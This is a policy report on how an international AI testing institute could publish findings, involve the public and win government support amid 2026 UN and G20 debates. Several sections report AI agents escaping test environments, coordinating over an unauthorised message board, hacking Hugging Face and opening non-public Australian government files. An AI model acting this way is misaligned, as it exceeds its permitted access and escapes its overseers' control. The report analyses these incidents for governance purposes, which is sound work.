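| Full publication | The method, the requests, the answers and the score | Anyone can check the work | Anyone can repeat the attack |
| Summary | That the safeguards failed, how long it took and how certain the testers are | Little help to attackers | Readers have to trust the institute |
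| Delayed release | A summary now, and the method once the developer has fixed the flaw | Outsiders can check the work eventually | They can't check it before the model's release |

The institute should have different publication rules for different kinds of findings. It could publish scores and general methods immediately, withhold the details of a working attack until the developer has fixed the flaw, and never publish instructions for making a weapon or test questions it plans to reuse.

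Delaying publication of a method works badly for open-weight models, because the method would still work on downloaded copies after any waiting period. The institute might have to withhold it indefinitely.

Trade secrets are less of an obstacle to openness than companies may claim. A competitor could profit from knowing how a developer trained its model, but would learn little of commercial value from the model's score on a hacking test, and can run a similar test itself once the model is on sale. A bad score mostly threatens the developer's reputation, which is a poor reason for secrecy.

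Outside researchers have asked for test reports to include more than scores. In September 2024 the American institute consulted academics and campaigners from 15 organisations, only three of which are recorded as being outside the United States. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024), they were concerned that reports covering only outcomes would make it hard to hold anyone to account. They wanted to know how a model had reached its result and whether developers had used the test results when they built their next model. A short follow-up note a few months after each test could cover the second point at almost no cost.

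Delays in publication also need an end date. In October 2026, about 400 scientists called for a register of serious AI security incidents that would "eventually" be public, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Without a date, publication can be postponed indefinitely, because each year somebody will have a reason to wait. It would be safer to publish automatically after, say, 90 days unless someone made a new case for secrecy.

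### Who decides on secrecy

In June 2026 Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that the American centre had orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. A press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), followed four days later. In August Khanna complained that the centre had also stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a decision that is hard to explain by the need to protect American companies' trade secrets. The complaints came from both parties, which suggests that the value of publication isn't a partisan question in Washington. However, the centre's staff had no right to publish if their superiors objected.

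In an international institute, a small committee of its own scientists could decide whether to publish a report. The developer would get two weeks to correct errors and identify trade secrets. A member government could ask for one delay of 90 days on security grounds, and a longer delay would need the support of two-thirds of members. The institute would also publish a list of the reports it was withholding, without their contents. The United States might refuse to join on these terms, since it asked developers in 2026 to keep models from a close ally until its own testers had finished. If founders instead gave the United States a veto over publication, other members could infer nothing from the lack of a published report on an American model.

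Member governments would reasonably expect to see more than the public does. But if each of 40 members had a 1% chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). So the institute could send members full results but let their experts read attack methods only on its premises.

### Scientists and governments in one organisation

Governments might ignore an institute run entirely by scientists, even if its reports were excellent, and scientists might not believe reports from an institute run by governments. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to solve this problem for the UN's scientific panel in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written before the General Assembly settled the panel's design.

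Morse and colleagues proposed a committee of 15 to 20 experts to write the panel's annual report and an advisory council of 40 states to approve it. Anyone could nominate an expert, and the UN Secretary-General would put together a list for the council to approve. The General Assembly would elect the council's members for three years, with perhaps three or four seats for each region and the rest open to all. They also wanted the leading AI countries to have seats by custom, because a council without them would lack credibility.

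The council could change the experts' wording only with a two-thirds majority (27 of 40 votes). A state that disagreed but lacked the votes could record its disagreement in a footnote. A government that wanted weaker wording would therefore need 26 allies, whereas in the IPCC one determined delegation can be enough to get it.

Four working groups would supply the material and publish preliminary drafts as soon as they had approved them. This is one of the best ideas in the proposal, because readers could compare the drafts with the final report and see what had changed. Governments would find it harder to remove an awkward finding without anyone noticing.

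The two-thirds rule has a weakness that Morse and colleagues don't address. The council would also need 27 votes to approve the report as a whole, so 14 states acting together could block it. The early drafts would reduce the damage, but there would be no official text. It would be safer to publish the report automatically, with footnotes, unless two-thirds of the council voted against it.

The rule on experts' independence excludes anyone who currently works for a government or company, or earns significant consultancy fees from one, but it admits former employees. It would therefore keep AISI's testers off the main committee, because they are government staff, while someone who left OpenAI last month could apply. Morse and colleagues relax the rule for working groups, allowing up to three people with industry ties in each group of 15 to 20. They also suggest AISI as vice-chair of the group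 on AI's capabilities and risks. Companies and campaigners would each have an advisory council. A council could add a footnote to the report only if all its members agreed, which would be rare among rival developers.

The UN chose a simpler design, with 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, so nobody has tried the council of states. Morse and colleagues support their case with older agencies. The IAEA has a board of 35 states, and ICAO has a council of 36 that appoints its technical experts. Both show that a few dozen governments can run a technical organisation for decades, but they deal with technologies that change much more slowly than AI.

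A testing institute could use this arrangement for its budget and annual report, but not for individual test results. The council would meet three times a year, so a finding would wait two months on average and up to four, by which time the model might already be on sale. States would instead have to agree on the rules in advance and then let the scientists apply them.

Seats on a council also don't guarantee that the tests will suit more countries. Participants in the American institute's consultation suggested involving anthropologists and linguists, because a model may misunderstand less widely used languages, and attackers could exploit this to bypass its safeguards. They also thought richer countries might have to share training, data and equipment before others could take part properly. For an institute with 40 members, such help might matter more than the voting rules.

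### Five ways to involve the public

When the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, the heads of AI companies spoke. According to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, Yoshua Bengio was the only other speaker besides the member states' representatives, and nobody spoke for civil society. Connected by Data, the group behind the People's Panel, had already sent the UN a submission suggesting how its Global Dialogue could hear from ordinary people. It describes at least five formats that an institute could also use.

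| Format | How it works | Main cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Showcase | Organisers display the results of earlier panels and let members of those panels speak | Cheap, but other people chose the questions |
| Live link | A panel meeting elsewhere questions experts by video | Cheap, but brief |
| Distributed dialogues | Local groups hold discussions with a shared toolkit and report back | Relies on unpaid organisers, and quality varies |
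| Transnational assembly | About 100 people from many countries learn and debate for 40 hours or more | Recruitment, facilitators and interpreters |
| Deliberative polling in over 100 countries | People answer a survey, discuss the subject with others, and answer again | The most expensive by far |

The submission gives no prices, so the figures here are rough estimates. Paying 100 assembly members an assumed $20 an hour for 40 hours would cost $80,000. Two interpreters for each of ten languages, at an assumed $100 an hour for the same hours, would add another $80,000. Recruitment, facilitators and local support would probably cost several times as much. Even at $1 million, the whole assembly would take up about 1% of the illustrative institute's budget. Polling 200 people in each of 100 countries for 16 hours, at the same hourly rate as assembly members, would cost $6.4 million in payments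 to participants alone, slightly more than the institute's computing budget.

Connected by Data has since developed these ideas into a "citizens' track", a permanent channel between local discussions of AI and the meetings where governments negotiate. It presented the plan in Geneva in July 2026 with a collection of more than 80 case studies, according to its staff note (2026). Its next goal is the 2027 AI summit in Geneva, according to its *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance*. Negotiators would set aside fixed points, which Davies calls "docking points", at which they had to consider what the public had said. Organisers would then tell participants what happened to their suggestions.

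Davies also claims that public participation makes institutions harder to capture. This is plausible, since people chosen by lot rarely hope to work at an AI company, and they would notice if the institute kept postponing a test they had asked for. But this protection also depends on who funds the assemblies. The plan asks funders to support them, and an assembly that relied on AI companies for funding would have the same weakness as a testing institute that did.

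### Can a small panel speak for the world?

In one sense, a group of 100 people cannot represent the whole world. If organisers drew its members at random from the world's population, a country with 1% of that population, such as Germany, would have no member about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Organisers can reserve places for each region, but a single member from Kenya still cannot represent all Kenyans.

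Repeating a public deliberation with separate groups does more to make its results reliable than enlarging it does. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a forum whose organisers recruited five groups separately, which made it five independent deliberations. Around 1,000 other people answered the same surveys before and after without taking part in the discussions. If opinion shifts the same way in all five groups but not among those other people, the discussions are a more likely explanation than the week's news or one persuasive speaker. Repeating the deliberation does not, however, give the participants a mandate from anyone.

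An institute could ask a public panel which harms to look for without treating the panel's conclusions as the will of humanity. A Brazilian member's fear of cloned voices on the telephone, for example, is worth testing whether or not most Brazilians share it. But governments should make the decisions on membership or powers.

The research group DemocracyNext makes the more practical objection that no global authority could enforce a global assembly's decisions. The group prefers local and regional assemblies. Its objection is strong against an assembly on AI in general, but weaker against one attached to an institute, because the institute could at least change its own tests in response.

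### Consultation without influence

People may also come to distrust an institution that asks for their views and then ignores them. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines how three governments invited public comments on AI policy. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. In each country, far fewer than 1% of people took part. Academics made 42 of the 73 Colombian submissions.

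The invitations explain some of this. American respondents faced 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions. The Colombian consultation was open for little more than a week. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments and used the relevant ones. But it published the final plan six days after the deadline, with the same structure and content as the draft.

Aaronson and Moreno judged that all three governments had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but none had been responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which held a series of public discussions, published an account of what people said, and set up a temporary expert group partly in response. Their judgement is more convincing for the other two governments.

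Aaronson and Moreno also argue that empty consultations are unlikely to build trust, but they didn't measure trust before or afterwards. They cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people in its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt views expressed in a public consultation. The University of Edinburgh cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into decisions about AI. Both figures show that people expect to have little influence, but not that empty consultations are the reason. Distrust can even encourage people to respond to a consultation. Aaronson and Moreno suggest this may have happened in Australia, where a scandal over automated welfare debts was in the news at the time.

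A British project had a better result. In 2025 more than 1,000 pupils discussed AI in education over six weeks, using materials the organisers gave their teachers. According to Connected by Data, which worked on the project and so isn't a neutral source, the government then changed its standards for generative AI in schools. The subject was narrow, and the department that asked the questions could act on the answers.

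An institute should therefore say in advance how much influence it is offering. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sets out "Democracy Levels" that an organisation could use to describe and check such a promise. A modest but real promise would be to let a standing panel choose one test a year, such as a test of whether AI assistants reveal personal data. Running the test ten times on each of 30 models would cost about $300,000 at the token prices assumed earlier, even if it were as long as AISI's network attacks. The institute would have to publish the results, or explain to the panel in writing why it couldn't run the test.

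## Who wants a new international body and who opposes it

These rules can take effect only if governments agree to found an institute. More governments began to consider founding one in 2026, after AI agents being tested got into other organisations' computer systems. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, were not among them.

### How the 2026 incidents changed the debate

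In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how this and other incidents shaped debate at the UN that September. On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also opened non-public files on his country's Medicare statistics portal. A government review later found that the agent had not reached any sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

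Albanese spoke on the day the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In the General Assembly's debate that month, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five in September 2022, four years earlier. The incidents explain only part of that rise, because ChatGPT had not yet been released at the time of the earlier debate.

The incidents are better evidence for rules on how developers contain agents during tests, and for prompt warnings between countries, than for an international testing institute. They all happened during tests, before the systems reached customers, so requiring outsiders to test models before release would not have prevented them. More testing could even cause more accidents, as Britain's AISI found in July. But the incidents also show that a mistake in one country's laboratory can reach another country's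 public services, and Australians had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

### Proposals for a new institution

| Proposal | New institution? | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, Finland and other signatories, September 2026 | Yes, for UN members to explore | Standards, help with verification and emergency meetings of states |
| Singapore, September 2026 | A UN treaty first | Standards and verification, as separate jobs |
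| About 400 scientists, October 2026 | Yes | Oversight of advanced AI |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | None announced | Independent assessments and better incident reporting |
| UN Secretary-General, November 2026 | Left open | A global framework for managing AI risks |

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September. Biometric Update counts 22 signatories, including the leaders of Canada, Australia, Germany, Singapore and the European Commission. The signatories want mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess models properly. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

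Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to A News, a Turkish broadcaster, but its proposed powers look weaker than the IAEA's. The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites, while "enabling" verification could mean only helping countries check on each other. If testers found that a new model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, the institution could bring ministers together within days. Nothing in the proposal would let it stop the release, so the developer's own government would have to do that.

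Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards five days later. He cited the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. Because countries don't trust each other, he would begin with comparable test methods and cross-border incident reports. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration in support. They argue that countries without major AI companies are building frontier models into public services but have no say over how developers make or release them. The proposal doesn't settle whether one country would have to accept another's test results, or whether an international body could enforce anything itself.

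Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks "from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases" and must now do the same for AI. The two examples suggest different kinds of body. Nuclear inspectors check whether states keep their promises, while the World Health Organization depends largely on governments to report outbreaks. Governments would find it easier to join an AI body that relied on their own reports, but also easier to hide things from it.

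In October about 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee advanced AI and for the register of serious incidents described in the previous section.

### Proposals for common rules

The Paris declaration came out of a remote meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron convened on 9 November. Libnanews reports that developers promised to disclose known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would list the non-sensitive results. The directory could help countries without testers, but the results they most need, such as whether a model can attack a bank, would probably be considered sensitive and left out.

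At the Security Council, the scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of two AI companies also asked mainly for shared rules and communication channels. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for secure channels for governments and experts to warn each other.

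Without a common definition of an incident, a minister who compared countries' totals would learn very little about whose models were safest. In AISI's accident in July, agents took 19 harmful actions in 10 attempts during one exercise. One country might report that as 19 incidents, another as 10 and a third as one.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closer to asking for an institution. He wanted narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, as well as evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models. Existing institutes could supply the evaluations, but verification between rivals would be harder without a tester both sides accepted.

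Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the safety discussions at the UN's Global Dialogue in July. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) writes that they want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They would build a common baseline from existing codes and standards, and set up a trust fund, like the one that supports the IPCC, to pay for poorer countries to take part. Their plan could start sooner than a new institution, though someone would still have to do the independent tests.

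The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has left open whether there should be a new international body. In September he called for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that he wanted countries to develop a globally inclusive framework within a year. That might be enough time to agree on principles and a reporting system, but it would be very little time to negotiate a treaty, choose a host country and hire testers.

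### The American case against a global body

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, explained the American objection when he told the UN Security Council that American legislators would regulate AI on behalf of the American people, and that other countries should do the same for theirs (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). This is a serious argument about democracy, because voters can remove a government whose rules are too strict or too loose but can't vote out the director of an international agency.

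The US government also worries about delay. New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* quotes Kratsios as saying in February 2026 that AI can't lead to a brighter future "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralised control". If a model could help doctors find cancers earlier, every month spent waiting for an international committee would lead to deaths. People rarely blame regulators for these deaths, because nobody can name the patients who would have benefited.

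Finally, the administration distrusts the international institutions themselves. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, it complained that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and are open to growing influence from the Chinese Communist Party, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026 the American delegate told the General Assembly that the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue were a "significant overreach" (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). The administration is unlikely to welcome a UN laboratory when it already objects to a panel that only summarises research.

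The US government prefers voluntary testing agreements with developers, shared centres to deal with software weaknesses, and existing criminal law. This approach can work quickly because nobody has to negotiate a treaty. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, made a related argument at a meeting of G20 ministers in September. He urged governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave product safety to companies, as Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports.

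The democratic argument is stronger against a global regulator than against a safety institute. An institute would tell legislators what a model can do and leave them to decide what to allow. Without that information, legislators are less able to regulate on the public's behalf. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global*, also argues that the existing patchwork of national and other standards can create or worsen harm across borders, and that a central coordinating mechanism could help.

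Huang's principle of waiting for actual harm is reasonable for many products, but the break-in at Hugging Face already was one. For biological weapons, waiting would be reckless. The concern about Chinese influence is harder to answer, because an institute that included China would have to give it some influence. Limiting which models each staff member can see would reduce the risk, though probably not enough to satisfy the current administration.

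### What the G20 agreed

Before the ministers met in North Carolina, a White House official said that the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Stan (2026), in *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, pointed out that this would keep other countries from founding any body that could write rules. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

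On 2 September all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles. U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a "historic moment of unity" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026). Business Standard and the Greek outlet InfoCom (*Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ*, 2026) reported that the principles urge members to avoid creating new regulatory bodies.

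The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) tells governments to rely on existing rules where they can and to limit new ones to problems that existing law can't handle. It calls on members to preserve national sovereignty over emerging technologies "while allowing for engagement in international discussions", and it supports voluntary international cooperation. A safety institute with voluntary state membership and no power to regulate would fit within those terms.

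Canada, Germany, Australia and the EU all belong to the G20, and their leaders signed the Norwegian and Finnish call less than three weeks after their ministers had endorsed the principles. They may have seen no conflict between the two texts, or given little weight to either because neither is binding.

### European law and better engineering

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has called the AI Act sufficient. There is a good case for this view. The Act already gives the European Commission legal powers over developers, and a new institution might spend years negotiating for weaker ones. It would also compete with the Commission's short-staffed AI Office for the same few experts.

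But most countries are outside the European market, and the dangerous behaviour of 2026 began in laboratories, where the Act may not apply. Virkkunen's position also seems less firm than "sufficient" suggests. At the G20 meeting she pointed to attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination, according to InfoCom. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen signed the call for an institution. Macron wants every region to develop its own AI and to be able to audit the models it uses. So the EU seems undecided about a new body rather than opposed to one.

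Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, sees the incidents as engineering failures. Much of the evidence supports him, including the configuration error behind Anthropic's accidents and AISI's lack of live monitoring. Developers and testers can correct such mistakes without a treaty.

However, some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when the testers had set the task up correctly, so engineering doesn't explain everything. Even if LeCun is entirely right, engineers can learn from each other's accidents only if they hear about them. His view therefore supports an international body that collects reports and shares solutions, but gives little support to one that polices models.

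Another objection is that a single global agency could hardly deal with problems as varied as those AI raises. Nabil makes this argument in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* and proposes that the UN update its existing institutions instead. This is a good reason not to make one agency responsible for weapons, jobs, copyright and privacy, but an institute that only tested frontier models would largely avoid the problem.

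### What China wants

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should form a consensus-based system of global AI governance as soon as possible. The Russian news site CNews, citing Politico, reports that he also wanted technical standards, better laws and plans for emergencies. He accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their lead through monopoly, and invited other countries to join China's own initiative on AI governance (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*).

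China's position sounds much more favorable to a new body than the American one, but China did not sign the Norwegian and Finnish call. A consensus requirement would also let China, or any other member, block decisions it opposed. Neither news account mentions an offer to let foreign testers examine Chinese models.

China's complaints are mostly about access to technology. Shortly before the G20 agreement, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to control AI, and criticised Anthropic for keeping its most powerful models from China. If the account reflects official thinking, Chinese negotiators would probably ask for access to technology in return for accepting inspections. The United States would find it hard to agree, since it already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China.

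The dispute extends beyond the two powers. In November, a UN General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and EU objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). CNews reports 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft, which covers only non-military AI. It is intended to widen developing countries' access to the technology and prevent a few companies and states from monopolising it.

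Some governments may have voted no because they opposed the sponsors, so the result is weak evidence of how much support a safety institute has. But the 79 votes in favour came from only about 41% of UN members. If the UN founded an institute, governments would probably have the same argument there over who must share technology with whom.

### With both powers or without them

An institute that included the United States and China could, in principle, examine nearly all the leading models. It could also reassure each country that the other was keeping its promises better than any other arrangement could. But its founders would have to overcome both an American refusal and Chinese conditions. They might wait years and end up with an institute that could do nothing either government disliked.

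Countries that want a new body could start without those that oppose it. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in July that countries need not wait for a structure that all 193 members accept. She was speaking about protecting children from AI, but she argued more broadly that coalitions can shape AI governance before a global framework exists, as they have on climate change and human rights.

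The signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish call could share the cost of a laboratory, agree on test methods and begin with open-weight models. They would still depend on foreign companies for early access to closed models. When the American directive of June 2026 barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. An institute testing them at the time would have had to stop.

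The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China leads, makes both routes harder. China already has its own organisation to develop, so it has less reason to accept a minority position in another. Developing countries may fear that joining a Western-led institute would look like choosing a side. American officials can also cite the Chinese-led organisation as evidence that international AI bodies increase Chinese influence.

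But the organisation has no known plans to test models, so a testing institute wouldn't duplicate its work. The institute's founders could publish general results, share basic test methods with the organisation's members, and admit any state that accepted the institute's security rules. Countries could then belong to both. China would not join at once, but it could join later more easily than if the founders had built the institute as an alliance against it.

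The Center on International Cooperation sees governance developing on three levels that might eventually converge: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and UN processes open to all countries. This seems a more realistic start than a single organisation that does everything. A coalition could do the testing, the United States and China could warn each other of accidents, and the UN could give other countries a voice. But none of the three would have to share information with the others.

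### Whether only a crisis will produce agreement

In March 2026, before the July break-in, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* warned that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. Events over the next few months partly tested this idea.

The incidents clearly helped put safety before the Security Council. They were probably one reason more than 20 leaders called for an institution, though Støre said he was responding to warnings from people in AI companies. The American position hardly changed. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later, after the incidents, he used almost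 the same words, although the United States did reach its narrow deal with China on incidents.

Supporters of the crisis theory could reply that nobody died in 2026, so the real crisis has yet to come. They may be right, but this reply makes the theory hard to disprove, because they can always say that a crisis that produced no agreement was too small.

The theory also does not hold for every form of cooperation, since governments founded the Network and the UN's scientific panel without a disaster. But both bodies are weak, so the theory may still hold for an institute with real powers.

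Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to warn others of a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross borders. They could move that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had staff who knew how to draft a convention. After an AI disaster, governments would have no comparable institution.

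A crisis can also make countries less willing to cooperate. When American officials became worried about powerful models in 2026, they restricted foreigners' access to them, even for a close ally's testers. A much worse incident might lead every government with a frontier developer to do the same. Anyone who expects agreement only after a disaster therefore has a strong reason to prepare test methods, a draft treaty and secure channels beforehand.

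### The meetings ahead

G20 leaders plan to meet at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and ministers want them to formally adopt the Carolina Principles. AI and other new technologies are one of three main themes (NDTV Profit, *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*). Negotiators have scheduled their last talks on the declaration for 11 and 12 December. The main dispute reported so far is about trade (Осколкова, 2026, *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20*). The summit might also bring the American and Chinese presidents together, Patrick (2026) reported in July in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, which would give them a chance to extend their deal on incidents.

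The UN General Assembly plans an informal meeting on responsible AI in New York on 15 December, the second day of the G20 summit. The meeting is meant to build political support before the next Global Dialogue in May 2027. The full Assembly is also due to vote on the Russian draft in December. Later in 2027 Switzerland will host the next AI summit, and early signs suggest it will return to safety and security after two summits with other priorities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*.

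Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to make AI a leading topic and advance international standards, Libnanews reports. He isn't known to have proposed a new institution. An official named public debt, reform of the financial system, private investment and development banks as possible British priorities, but not AI, according to the Greek news site MyPortal, which cites Reuters. That list may cover only the financial side of the presidency.

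The British G20 summit is planned for Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, a few days after Guterres's year runs out. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block any call there for a new institution. Britain has a better chance of getting agreement on common test methods and incident reports, which the Carolina Principles already allow for.
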